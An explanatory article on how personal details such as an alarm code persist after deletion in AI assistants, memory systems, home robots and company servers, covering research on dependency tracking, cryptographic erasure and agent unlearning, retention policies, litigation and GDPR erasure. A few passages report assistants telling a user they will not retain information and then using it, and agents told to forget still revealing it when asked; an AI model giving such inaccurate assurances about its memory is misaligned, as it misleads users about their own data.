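OpenAI tells users who want to remove a remembered detail to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then check the memory summary, other chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Archived chats can also hold the detail, because archiving only removes a chat from the main list. The summary can omit things that ChatGPT remembers, so a detail's absence from it doesn't confirm that the detail is gone.

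Microsoft 365 Copilot also keeps a saved memory until the user deletes it, even if she has deleted the chat it came from. Turning off the memory feature doesn't delete anything. The user has to remove memories one at a time or press "Delete all memories". Copilot also draws details from past chats, and a separate setting controls this.

The order of these steps can matter. If the householder's robot writes notes in the background, she should delete the conversation first and the notes second, so that the software can't use the conversation to write them again. Both ChatGPT and Copilot offer a temporary chat that doesn't add to memory, which would have been the better choice on Monday. But in a workplace, the employer's retention policy may still apply to a temporary Copilot chat.

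### What Ohrimenko found in ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini

In August 2026, Ohrimenko tried the narrower kinds of deletion on three commercial assistants. She told a fact to ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked it to forget what she had said, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. ChatGPT has no control for deleting a single message, so she would have had to delete the whole conversation.

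With Microsoft 365 Copilot, she also removed the fact from the list of saved memories. Copilot replied that it would not retain the information, then referred to it again later in the same chat. The saved memory was gone, but the chat history still contained the original sentence.

Gemini lets users delete individual messages. Ohrimenko told it that she lived in Paris and asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums. She then deleted the two messages that named the city, along with those around them. The remaining replies said that swimming in the Seine was generally prohibited and recommended the Louvre. When she asked for a job application paragraph naming her preferred city, Gemini, running its 3.6 Flash model, wrote "Paris". She wasn't in France at the time, so her location can't explain the answer.

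These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often each product fails. Ohrimenko told the companies about them, and the companies acknowledged her reports.

A mention of the Louvre can reveal that someone's home city is Paris, but no remark about bedtime or the back door can reveal an arbitrary four-digit alarm code. The code survives only where someone or something has copied it, so a search for "4417" finds many of the copies, though it would miss "double four, one seven", which a speech recogniser might well produce. A text search is much less useful for a fact such as "we are away for the first two weeks of August", because a later reply about watering the plants may imply it without repeating a word.

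Ohrimenko also tested plain requests to forget on two small OpenAI models, in a program that kept the whole conversation. An invented user gave the model ten facts about herself and asked it to remove one. Across 100 such users, GPT-4.1-nano could still answer the question about the removed fact 96% of the time and GPT-5-nano 98.5%, though their instructions were to honour removal requests. In a second test, with longer facts about fictional authors, GPT-5-nano's accuracy on the facts it was supposed to forget rose from 89% to 95%. Ohrimenko suggests that the requests had repeated the facts and so brought them closer to the questions. A user who types "Forget that my alarm code is 4417" likewise adds another copy of the code to the conversation.

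### Tracing what depends on a message

Ohrimenko's remedy begins with a definition. The dependence set of a message m contains m itself and every later reply that the model produced with m in its context, either directly or through other replies:

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(r₁) ∪ Dep(r₂) ∪ …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the replies that had m in their context. Each has its own dependence set, and the process stops at replies the software never used again. To delete m properly, the software has to delete m's whole dependence set.

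Suppose Monday's conversation has eight messages, and the householder's are the odd-numbered ones. She gives the alarm code in message 1, and the robot answers in message 2 that it has noted 4417. In message 3 she asks for a reminder, and in message 4 the robot promises to remind her at eleven to enter 4417. Messages 5 and 6 are about the back door. In message 7 she asks what she has to do before bed, and in message 8 the robot tells her to enter 4417 at eleven.

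The dependence set of message 1 depends on which messages the software supplied for each reply.

| Reply | Context if the software sends everything | Context if it sends the last five messages | Context if it sends only relevant messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1, 3 |
| 6 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 5 |
| 8 | 1–7 | 3–7 | 4, 7 |
| Dependence set of message 1 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |

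With a five-message limit, message 1 is outside the window when the model writes message 8, but message 4 is still inside and repeats the code. Message 8 therefore belongs to the set even though the model no longer had the householder's original sentence.

The definition is strict. Message 6 is only about whether the back door is locked, but it belongs to the set in two of the three cases because the code was in the context when the model wrote it. If the model writes every reply with the previous exchange in its context, deleting one message means deleting every reply after it. Ohrimenko accepts that a weaker definition could be enough for some applications, such as one that requires deleting only the replies that had the message directly in their context.

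Her own system, DeLLM, keeps the sets small by giving the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the new question. It stores all messages in a database and records which ones went into which reply. When someone requests a deletion, DeLLM finds the matching messages, follows the recorded links forward and deletes everything it reaches.

In the test with 100 invented users, the models could answer questions about the removed fact only 2.5% of the time after DeLLM deleted it. Models with no memory got 1% to 1.7% right by guessing. Accuracy on the facts users wanted to keep stayed at 100%. A simpler method, deleting every message that resembles the request, did worse in a smaller test on 20 of the users. A moderate setting left 9% of the deleted facts answerable and cut accuracy on the facts to be kept from 100% to 86%. A setting strict enough to match DeLLM's deletion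 cut that accuracy to about 26%.

Selecting only five messages can also reduce accuracy. On a set of ready-made conversations, accuracy with GPT-4.1-nano was 79%, compared with 84% when the model had the full history, because the answer was sometimes in a message that DeLLM hadn't selected. With the longer facts about authors, the short context raised accuracy from 68% to 89%.

DeLLM can't trace information that a user repeats. If the householder mentions the code again on Tuesday, no record links her new message to the old one, so the software has to search for the new one. Ohrimenko proposes that the system show the user every message it is about to delete, with the reason, and ask her to confirm. Ohrimenko would treat a summary as another reply with recorded sources, so that the software could rewrite it from the remaining messages.

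Lin and colleagues describe a study in which the same problem affected an agent's skills. The agent had learned new procedures from old ones, and some of the old ones were harmful. Removing only the harmful originals restored little of the agent's lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them restored more, but not all of it.

### Deleted text that stays in the files

DeLLM is meant to stop the model from receiving deleted messages, and Ohrimenko's definition allows a system to do this by marking them as unavailable. This doesn't protect them from someone who copies the storage. Ameur and colleagues show what such a person could find in mem0. They gave version 2.2.1 six messages containing three secrets, including a door code, and mem0 wrote 11 memories. They then searched for each topic and deleted every match, as a user would. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but mem0's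 files still contained all three.

Some of the deleted text was in the database that holds the memories and their embeddings, where deleted rows can stay in free space. The rest was in a history table, where mem0 records changes to each memory. When a user deletes a memory, mem0 writes the old text into that table by design. If a householder's robot ran mem0 in its standard form, deleting the note "alarm code: 4417" would add a fresh copy of it to the history.

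### One key that unlocks a whole family of records

Linera, the system that Ameur and colleagues built, applies to individual records the cryptographic erasure that some devices use in a factory reset. A separate key for each record wouldn't be enough, because destroying the key to the householder's sentence leaves the keys to the summary and the fact intact. Linera therefore calculates each record's key from the keys of the records it came from:

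key of a message = F(S, t)

key of a note = H(keys of its parents, F(S, t))

S is a master secret, and t is a random tag that identifies the record. F turns the two into a value that nobody can predict without S. H is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. A note's parents are all the records that were in the model's context when it wrote the note. Ohrimenko uses the same principle.

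The assistant makes a daily summary from Monday's sentence and a profile entry from the summary. To read the profile entry, the software needs the summary's key, and to calculate that key it needs the sentence's key. Once it can no longer calculate F for the sentence, it can't open the sentence, the summary or the profile entry. Copies in backups and old flash pages become unreadable too, because the software doesn't have to find them. The F term in a note's key lets the user destroy a wrong note without destroying the message it came from.

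The remaining problem is how to delete one value of F while keeping all the others. Linera arranges the values as the ends of a tree, with the master secret at the root, and uses a one-way function to calculate each value from the one before it on the path from the root. In a tree with four ends, A, B, C and D, the software would delete A by keeping the value for B and the value at the fork that leads to C and D, then deleting the root and everything else on the path to A. It can still calculate B, C and D, but nobody can work backwards to A. Linera's tree has 32 levels, so each deletion adds at most 32 stored values of 40 bytes, or 1,280 bytes. With a million records, a typical deletion took about nine milliseconds.

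Ameur and colleagues tested the system on ten very long conversations, totaling 5,953 messages, from the public collection LoCoMo. They hid 71 secrets in the conversations, such as a door code and the invented name of a building manager. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, wrote the memories. The user then deleted the 71 messages containing the secrets, and an imagined attacker got every file and every current key. The attacker could read the records that were still accessible, search the raw files, compare embeddings with likely sentences, and look for notes that still mentioned the topic.

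After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of the 71 secrets. When each record had its own key, the attacker still recovered 67, because the model had copied the secrets into notes that had their own keys. With Linera, the attacker recovered none. In some of the 67 cases, the attacker only learned the topic or picked the right sentence out of 100 candidates, but for 60 secrets a readable note contained the exact number or name.

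The researchers also tried a less demanding rule that treated only the three most similar records as a note's parents. Under this rule, the topics of 13 secrets leaked because the model had sometimes used a message that the rule didn't select. Only the rule that counts the entire context has a mathematical proof.

The proof assumes that the attacker never obtains an old copy of the master secret, so ordinary flash is a poor place to keep it. The researchers suggest using a dedicated security chip or a file sealed by one. Deleting a message with Linera also doesn't remove readable copies made earlier, or a second message in which the householder repeated the code. The file still shows which records came from which, so an attacker can see that a deleted message had, for example, nine descendants, but can't read them.

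### How much else is lost

Linera deletes every note that the model wrote with the deleted message in view, including notes unrelated to it. A note written with f messages in view therefore survives only if the user deletes none of them. We can estimate the loss by assuming that she deletes each message independently with probability p. The note then survives with probability (1 − p)ᶠ.

For p = 1%, a note built from 130 messages has a 0.99¹³⁰, or about 0.27, chance of surviving, so about 73% of such notes are lost. For a note built from four messages, the chance is 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, so about 4% are lost. A summary of a whole session that also draws on earlier summaries easily depends on more than a hundred messages, because each earlier summary adds all the messages it was built from.

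The measured losses were close to the formula's predictions. When Qwen2.5-7B summarised whole sessions, each note was built from an average of 181.5 messages, and deleting 1% of all messages destroyed 73.0% of the notes. Putting 181.5 into the formula gives 84%, which is too high because many notes were built from far fewer messages. Applied to each note's actual message count, the formula predicted 77.2%.

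| | Notes from whole sessions | Notes from four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets recovered after ordinary deletion, of 71 | 70 | 70 |
| Secrets recovered with one key per record | 67 | 69 |
| Secrets recovered with Linera | 0 | 0 |
| Notes destroyed when the user deletes 1% of messages | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Notes destroyed when she deletes 10% | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| Answer score before any deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
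| Answer score after deleting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score after remaking the lost notes | 27.9 | 31.8 |

The answer score, from 0 to 100, measures the word overlap between the correct answers and those the model gives using only the notes. Short extracts scored higher than session summaries even before any deletion. They also contained secrets word for word more often, so a maker that switched to them without linking the keys would make leaks slightly more likely.

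A householder who deletes one sentence from three years of conversation removes far less than 1% of it, but she may lose more notes than she expects. In an earlier run with a smaller model, deleting a single message destroyed 58 notes on average. mem0 shows its model the last ten messages whenever it writes a memory. When Ameur and colleagues added Linera to mem0 and deleted two of six messages, one of the 11 memories survived.

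The model can replace the lost notes by writing new ones for each affected session from the messages and memories that remain. The new notes get new keys with no link to the deleted sentence. After a 1% deletion, the model had to redo 169 sessions, which took 19 minutes on one data-centre processor. With four-message extracts, it had to redo only 57 short passages. This works only if the software has kept the original messages. A robot that deleted its transcripts every night and kept only the notes would hold less about its owner, but it couldn't rebuild a summary after a deletion.

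The tested models had at most about seven billion weights. Larger commercial models may copy secrets into their notes more or less often, which would change the figures for ordinary deletion and for separate keys. Linera's protection doesn't depend on how the model writes.

### Clearing an agent in the middle of a task

Besides these stored records, the running program may also contain the code if the robot is working when the householder makes her request. If she has asked it to get the house ready for the night, its current plan may include "enter 4417 at eleven", its summary of the task so far may mention the code, and the key-value cache holds numbers computed from the plan and the summary.

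In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the removal of this material "execution-state unlearning". It succeeds if the agent then behaves as if it had never received the information. They tested several deletion methods by this standard in 280 simulated tasks, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. In each task, the agent received a piece of information, used it in an answer and often worked it into a summary or plan. The researchers then applied a deletion method and gave the agent a new request for which the information would be useful.

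Deleting the stored memory record had no effect on how often the information leaked, which was in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. When the original text was removed from the session but the summary and plan remained, the information still leaked in 39% to 94% of cases.

An instruction to forget looked better at first, with leaks in 0% to 72% of cases. The researchers then asked the same agents six differently worded questions, and in every case they tried, at least one question got the agent to reveal the information. Asking "what were you told to forget?" was often enough. The information was still in the agent's context, and the instruction had only made the agent less likely to mention it.

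Cutting only the relevant stretch out of the key-value cache also failed. The model had computed the later entries while the deleted text was still present, and the information still leaked in up to 93% of cases. The gap also made the agent's actions worse than they were with the full cache. Lin and colleagues cite a related result, in which a system sometimes made a different decision when it reused a cache than when it computed a new one from the same visible text.

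Deleted information can influence an agent's choices without appearing in its output. In another test, the user had excluded one of two almost equivalent suppliers, then withdrew that preference. An agent never given the preference avoided that supplier 32% of the time. Agents that were told to forget the preference, or had its memory record deleted, avoided the supplier every time. They never gave the reason, so a search of their output for the deleted text would have found nothing.

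The method that worked, selective replay, goes back to the moment before the information arrived. A running agent's state at each step follows from its previous state and whatever it has just received. Until the householder says the code, the real agent and its imaginary twin are identical, so the software can keep everything up to that point, including the matching part of the cache. It has to recompute every later state with the code left out. If the code arrives at step τ of a T-step session, the software repeats T − τ + 1 steps. For a code given at step 30 of 40, that is 11 steps, compared with 40 for a complete rerun.

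Selective replay leaked nothing in response to any of the questions, and in the supplier test the agents chose as if they had never heard the preference. It recomputed an average of 133 tokens per task, compared with 1,235 for a complete rerun. Part of that saving arose because half of the later steps in these tests were unrelated to the deleted information, so the software could reload them instead of generating them again.

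A robot maker would need to record where each piece of information entered and what the software made from it, and household products may not do this. Without such records, the householder's safest course is to stop the task, delete the conversation and the notes, and start a new session. Otherwise the software may load the code again from a note she missed.

Replay has limits in a house. Yao and colleagues simulate any step with real consequences, so that the agent doesn't place an order twice. A robot would similarly have to replay "lock the front door" without moving. The method also assumes that everything the agent received later would have been the same, but the householder might have said different things if the robot had never mentioned the code. If the robot has already sent 4417 to the neighbour who feeds the cat, replay can't take the message back.

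## Getting the company's copies deleted

Even after the householder has cleared the robot and the assistant's notes, Monday's conversation may remain on the servers of the robot's maker and of the company that supplies the language model. She can't wipe those servers herself, so she depends on a delete button, the companies' published rules and, in some countries, a legal right to deletion.

### What the delete button starts

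When a user deletes a conversation, it usually disappears from their screen at once. The service marks the record as deleted and stops showing it, but keeps it for a retention period, which is how long the company keeps data, including data users have deleted from view. The delay lets the company restore chats that people deleted by mistake. When the period ends, a program removes the record from the live databases.

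Backups take longer to clear. A company usually writes them as large files that nobody edits afterwards, so a deleted conversation stays in a backup until the whole backup expires. The two delays add up. If a company clears its live systems 30 days after a deletion and keeps each backup for 90 days, the last backup containing the code 4417 dates from day 30 and expires on day 120. If the company restores a backup before then, the code returns to the live database unless the company reapplies its list of deletions.

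*How Google retains data we collect* says that removing data from the company's active systems takes about two months, often including up to a month in which the user can recover it. Encrypted backups can hold the data for up to six months. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) gives a deletion period of 30 days for most of the company's services.

The table shows the terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in 2025. Companies revise these terms, so a user should check the current page before relying on a number.

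| Service | After a user deletes a conversation | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Leaves the account at once and OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Legal or security reasons |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Leaves OpenAI's systems within 30 days; administrators decide how long other chats stay | Legal duties |
| OpenAI's programming interface | Inputs and outputs leave the logs after 30 days, deleted or not; the developer controls stored conversations | Legal duties; with a "zero data retention" agreement, OpenAI keeps nothing |
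| Claude, consumer accounts | Leaves the history at once and Anthropic's systems within 30 days | Up to two years for chats flagged as breaking the usage rules |
| Gemini, consumer accounts | Leaves active systems in about two months and backups within six | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

Google's exception for human review is the hardest for users to get around, because Google separates reviewed chats from the account, so deleting a chat doesn't delete the reviewed copy. The separation hides the user's identity from the reviewer, but the chat may still contain an alarm code or a street name. Since 2025, Anthropic has kept consumers' chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them and doesn't delete them.

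The robot's maker chooses the settings for any of these services it uses, and it also has its own servers. Its privacy notice should list what it collects there, which may be mainly technical data. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, for a four-legged robot used mostly at workplaces, describes performance data that customers may send to the company to help it find and fix faults.

### The court order that kept deleted chats

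OpenAI's 30-day rule has an exception for data that the law requires it to keep. In 2025, a court order required the company to keep data from most kinds of ChatGPT account under that exception.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI systems, and other news organisations later joined (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence, including logs of chats that users had deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the court wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence. For example, someone who had used ChatGPT to read an article without paying might be more likely to delete the chat.

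At a hearing in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without an order. So on 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", including data that a user had asked it to delete or that a privacy law might require it to delete.

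The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and the programming interface (API). ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. Business customers with zero data retention agreements were also exempt, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. If a home robot used the API without such an agreement, the order would have affected its owner, who probably wouldn't have known. OpenAI would have put the owner's deleted conversation in a separate store that only a small legal and security team at the company could open.

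OpenAI argued that the order broke its privacy commitments to users and went far beyond what the case needed. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected its objections. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that Stein pointed to OpenAI's user agreement, which allowed the company to retain data for legal proceedings.

The duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved on 9 October. OpenAI went back to its 30-day rule for most users, but it still held some user data from April to September 2025, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The period probably starts before the order because chats deleted from mid-April onwards were still within their 30 days on 13 May. OpenAI also had to keep data from accounts that the Times had flagged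 (Willison, 2025).

In a separate dispute over what OpenAI had to disclose, Wang ordered the company on 7 November 2025 to give the publishers 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, and in December she refused to reconsider, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the results. Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

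Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards Wang relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting how the parties may use the material. The sample contained at most one log in 500, so any one conversation was unlikely to be in it. Removing identifying details would help protect an alarm code, since a burglar could do little with 4417 without an address.

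The publishers also accused OpenAI of deleting too much. In January 2026 they demanded that it retrieve and share potentially millions of deleted chats, as Belanger reported in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (2026). In July they asked the court to punish the company, accusing it of hiding its ability to search its data and destroying millions of chat histories. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to Crane-Newman in *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI*, published by the New York Daily News, one of the plaintiffs. On 14 August, OpenAI told the court that it hadn't violated a preservation order, as Moreno reported in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026). As of 2 November 2026, the court had not ruled on the main copyright question, according to Rijo in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against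 New York Times* (2026).

A company normally keeps a deleted chat no longer than its published retention period, but a lawsuit that doesn't involve the user can extend that time. The customers with zero data retention were unaffected because the company had no stored chats of theirs to hand over.

### Bondu's open portal

Long retention also gives strangers more to find if the company protects the records badly. Bondu, a San Francisco company, sells a talking AI toy for children aged three to nine. In January 2026, the security researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis opened the company's internal web portal in minutes, using only an ordinary Gmail account.

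The portal held more than 50,000 transcripts, which the researchers described as virtually every conversation children had ever had with the toy. It also showed the children's names, birth dates, likes and dislikes, and the names of family members. Anyone with a Google account could have read all this. A letter from the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, which Senator Margaret Wood Hassan signed on 3 February, draws on the press report and Thacker's account of the discovery.

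Bondu acted quickly to close the hole. Its website had claimed that it encrypted data and limited access to core team members who needed it. But one of the researchers noted that the whole team shared customer support work, so everyone had access.

Hassan asked how long Bondu kept transcripts and why, whether it stored them elsewhere or with other companies, and whether it could recover data that a parent had deleted. She also asked whether staff checked data for evidence of a crime before deleting it at a parent's request. Deletion can conflict with child protection, because a transcript in which a child describes abuse may be the only record of it. But checking for such transcripts means that an employee or a program reads the family's conversations.

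Deleting a child's chats from the parent's app would have reduced the risk only if Bondu also removed them from the portal's database. The discovery doesn't show that anyone besides the researchers read the transcripts, and Hassan asked Bondu what evidence it had about whether anyone else did.

### What the Unitree G1 sent

Bondu's customers knew they were talking to an online service, but the dispute over the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot, is about what data it sends without a user's request. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, reported that a G1 sent data to outside servers every 300 seconds.

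The robot encrypts its messages, so Mayoral-Vilches intercepted them inside it, just before encryption. In a ten-minute capture on 9 September 2025, he recorded status reports of about 4.5 kilobytes each. They contained battery voltages and temperatures, the robot's tilt and heading, its joint positions, a list of running programs, and processor and memory use. The connections opened within five seconds of start-up. He found no request for consent and no way to opt out.

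His claims about sound and pictures rest on weaker evidence. On the robot, he found a camera feed, software that could stream video to a server, and a program that continuously took in sound from the microphones. He concluded from these that the G1 could act as a listening device. But he lists no audio, images or transcripts among the contents of the captured reports.

His traffic figures also count against continuous recording, at least during those ten minutes. The robot sent 214,679 bytes in total, 187,378 to one server and 27,301 to another. Ten minutes of uncompressed speech at 32,000 bytes a second would take 19.2 million bytes. Even speech compressed to 6,000 bits a second, near the lower limit of common formats, would take 450,000. The study also gives a transmission rate of 1.03 megabits a second for the first server, but ten minutes at that rate would come to about 77 million bytes,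 some 400 times the recorded amount. However, a transcript of ten minutes of talk takes only about 9,000 bytes, so the volume alone can't rule out that a robot is sending one.

IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes the finding more cautiously than the study's summary, saying that the data "could potentially include" audio and visual information. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from CIIRC, a robotics institute in Prague, says the risk is documented well enough to act on, but that nobody has independently replicated the findings at scale across the robot's software versions.

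Unitree replied in September 2025, in a statement that also addressed a Bluetooth flaw in its robots. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), the company said its robots work offline by default and users must authorise an internet connection. It said connected robots send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the local region. PC Gamer's *Horrible news* quotes the company: "Without user authorization, we do not collect any private or sensitive data."

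Battery and motor readings count as "health status", so the two accounts of what the reports contain are closer than they first appear. They disagree about where the servers are, since Mayoral-Vilches traced them to China. They also disagree about consent, since an owner may authorise Wi-Fi to get software updates without realising that this also authorises regular reports.

An owner can't ask a company to delete records she doesn't know about, and with a robot like this, preventing the upload is easier. Mayoral-Vilches recommends putting the robot on an isolated Wi-Fi network and disabling Bluetooth. Blocking the robot's outgoing traffic at the router would stop the reports too, but it would also disable any feature that needs the maker's servers.

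### The history behind a Roomba

A robot that never holds a conversation can still build up a detailed record of a home. In *So fresh, so clean*, Onik, Alsmadi and colleagues (2024) examined the data iRobot's servers held about a Roomba J series vacuum cleaner. They placed a program between the phone app and the servers, decrypted the traffic and identified six undocumented interfaces. They then wrote PyRoomba, a tool that signs in to the account and requests the data directly.

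The servers returned the owner's name, email address and country, and the times when she had registered and last signed in. For each cleaning run, they returned the duration, the area covered, the places where the robot had found dirt, and whether someone had started the run from the app or by hand. The researchers could redraw the rooms from map coordinates. The tool also produced download links for pictures the robot had taken of obstacles. These pictures were encrypted, but the servers supplied the keys with the links.

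Onik and colleagues compared PyRoomba's results with the official app's over six runs in two rooms. PyRoomba gave more detail, including the names of objects the robot had photographed. In a staged crime scene, the robot's records showed a body and knives as obstacles or hazards.

The researchers obtained all of this without connecting to the robot, so a reset that cleared only the vacuum cleaner would not have deleted it. The app also doesn't show everything the company holds, so an owner who finds nothing sensitive there still needs a legal right to ask what else the company has.

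### The right to erasure

In the European Union, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her that right, and Article 17 lets her demand erasure. Article 17 applies when the company no longer needs the data for their original purpose, or when she withdraws the consent it relied on and it has no other legal ground for processing them. It also applies when she successfully objects to the processing, when the processing was unlawful, when another law requires erasure, or when an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

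Article 17 has five groups of exceptions. A company may keep data it needs for freedom of expression and information, for a legal duty or an official task in the public interest, for public health, for archives, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair, or for legal claims. The exceptions cover only the data needed for these purposes, so a maker that needs an invoice for its tax records can't keep Monday's conversation for that reason.

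The exception for legal duties covers duties under EU law or the law of a member state, so an American court order doesn't automatically fall under it. A company in OpenAI's position could try the exception for legal claims instead, but it would have to argue that it needs the particular chats. The October 2025 agreement avoided most of this conflict by leaving European conversations out of the data OpenAI had to keep.

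Under Article 19, a company that erases data must report the erasure to everyone it passed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It must also name those recipients if the person asks. The householder can therefore find out which model company received the code, even if the robot's manual doesn't mention one.

### The duty to keep logs

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, makes some companies keep logs. Article 12 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic logging of events, so that investigators can identify dangerous situations and makers can monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require makers and the organisations using the systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

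These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had moved the date for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A home robot that chats and fetches things may fall outside both groups.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, will also require certain machines, including some factory and warehouse robots, to record data on their safety software's decisions. That data must remain available for a year. The regulation excludes most household appliances.

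Keeping a safety log conflicts with erasure less than it seems to. The log can record that a robot received a voice command at 19:04, classified it as "disarm alarm" and carried it out, without recording the words or digits spoken. A maker that chooses to write whole conversations into its safety log can't easily claim that the AI Act forced it to keep them.

### Records that nobody can erase

Some researchers want robots to carry a recorder that their owners can't wipe. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states. They argued that without it, investigators may be unable to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, or who was responsible.

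If a robot knocks an elderly man down the stairs, his family needs to know whether it failed to see him, followed a bad instruction or had a faulty motor. The maker has a stake in the answer, as does the owner if she changed a safety setting. If either could delete the record, it would be weak evidence. Records can also help in cases unrelated to robot faults. Onik and colleagues mention the murder of Angie White, in which voice commands stored in Amazon's cloud helped investigators establish a timeline and build the case against her husband.

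The privacy objection is that a home robot would also record children, guests and carers who never agreed to it, whereas pilots know about the cockpit recorder and accept it as part of their work. The robot's owner couldn't remove an intimate conversation or an alarm code, and a court, a thief or a careless company could later expose it. People who know they can't erase a record may also stop speaking freely at home.

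New cars in the EU must have an event data recorder that the driver can't switch off, but it keeps only a short period around a collision and overwrites the rest. It stores technical data such as speed and braking, not speech. As a compromise, a robot could have a similar recorder for its joint positions, motor commands and obstacle readings, and save the last half-minute when it detects a fall or someone presses the emergency stop.

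This works less well if the accident began with a conversation. Suppose the robot unlocks the door for a burglar because it heard someone say 4417. Joint positions would show only that it opened the door, and investigators would also need to know what it heard and how its software interpreted the words. The maker could encrypt a short stretch of speech so that neither the maker nor the owner could decrypt it alone, and delete it after a fixed time if nobody reports an incident. The household still couldn't erase the recording immediately.

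### Making an erasure request

The householder can take the steps below to have Monday's conversation deleted. The deadlines come from the GDPR. California's privacy law also gives consumers a right to deletion, and the company has 45 days to respond, which it can extend by another 45.

1. Change the alarm code, if she hasn't already, because the companies may take weeks to reply.

2. Find out who holds the data. The maker's privacy notice should name the responsible company, a contact for privacy requests and the kinds of company that receive data. If she has her own account with a model company, she needs to write to that company as well.

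3. Ask for a copy of the data before deleting anything, if she wants to know what the company holds. The copy may reveal recordings or summaries that the app doesn't show. It will also be a new copy of the conversation, so she should store it safely and delete it afterwards.

4. Delete the conversation and the notes with the product's own controls, and write down the date. The retention period normally starts then. She should keep the account open for now, because the company may need it to confirm who she is.

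5. Send a written request for erasure under Article 17. It should give the account's email address, the robot's serial number, and the date and approximate time of the conversation, but not the code itself. She should list what she wants erased: recordings, transcripts, summaries, saved memories, logs and any samples set aside for human review or training. If the company relied on her consent, she should say that she withdraws it.

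6. Ask when the data will leave the live systems and when the last backup will expire, which recipients the company has told, and what it is keeping under which exception. A precise answer also gives her something to check later.

7. Wait up to one month for a reply. The company can take two more months for a complex request, but must tell her so, with reasons, within the first. It may ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts, and it normally can't charge a fee.

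8. If the company refuses or doesn't answer, complain to the national data protection authority or go to court. A refusal must come with reasons, and the exception the company names determines what she can challenge.

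## Removing a conversation from a trained model

An erasure request covers the records a company has stored. If the company has already trained a model on Monday's conversation, the model's weights may also hold traces of it, and deleting the transcript doesn't change the weights.

### Whether anyone trained on the conversation

Whether a conversation is used to train a model depends mainly on the type of account. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on an individual's ChatGPT conversations unless she opts out. It doesn't train on what business customers send through its programming interface unless they choose to share it. The business rule covers a home robot's conversations if its maker uses that interface, but the maker can choose to share them with OpenAI and may also train its own model on them.

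These are the rules for the main consumer assistants:

| Service | Does the company train on chats? | What opting out covers | What the company may still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | New conversations | The whole conversation, if the user rates a reply |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, unless the user switches the setting off | New chats, and stored chats in future training runs | Chats that safety software has flagged, for safety work |
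| Gemini | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Future chats | Feedback and the last 24 hours of chats sent with it |
| Copilot, personal accounts | Yes, unless the user opts out; some regions have been exempt | Future conversations | Conversations, for other product improvements, advertising and security |

Anthropic used to train on Claude chats only if the user had enabled it, but reversed this in 2025 (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). In Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* (2024), Microsoft said that opting out would exclude a user's "past, present, and future" data, but it now mentions only future conversations. An undated guide from The Windows Club describes Copilot's training as on by default, with the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area exempt at the time.

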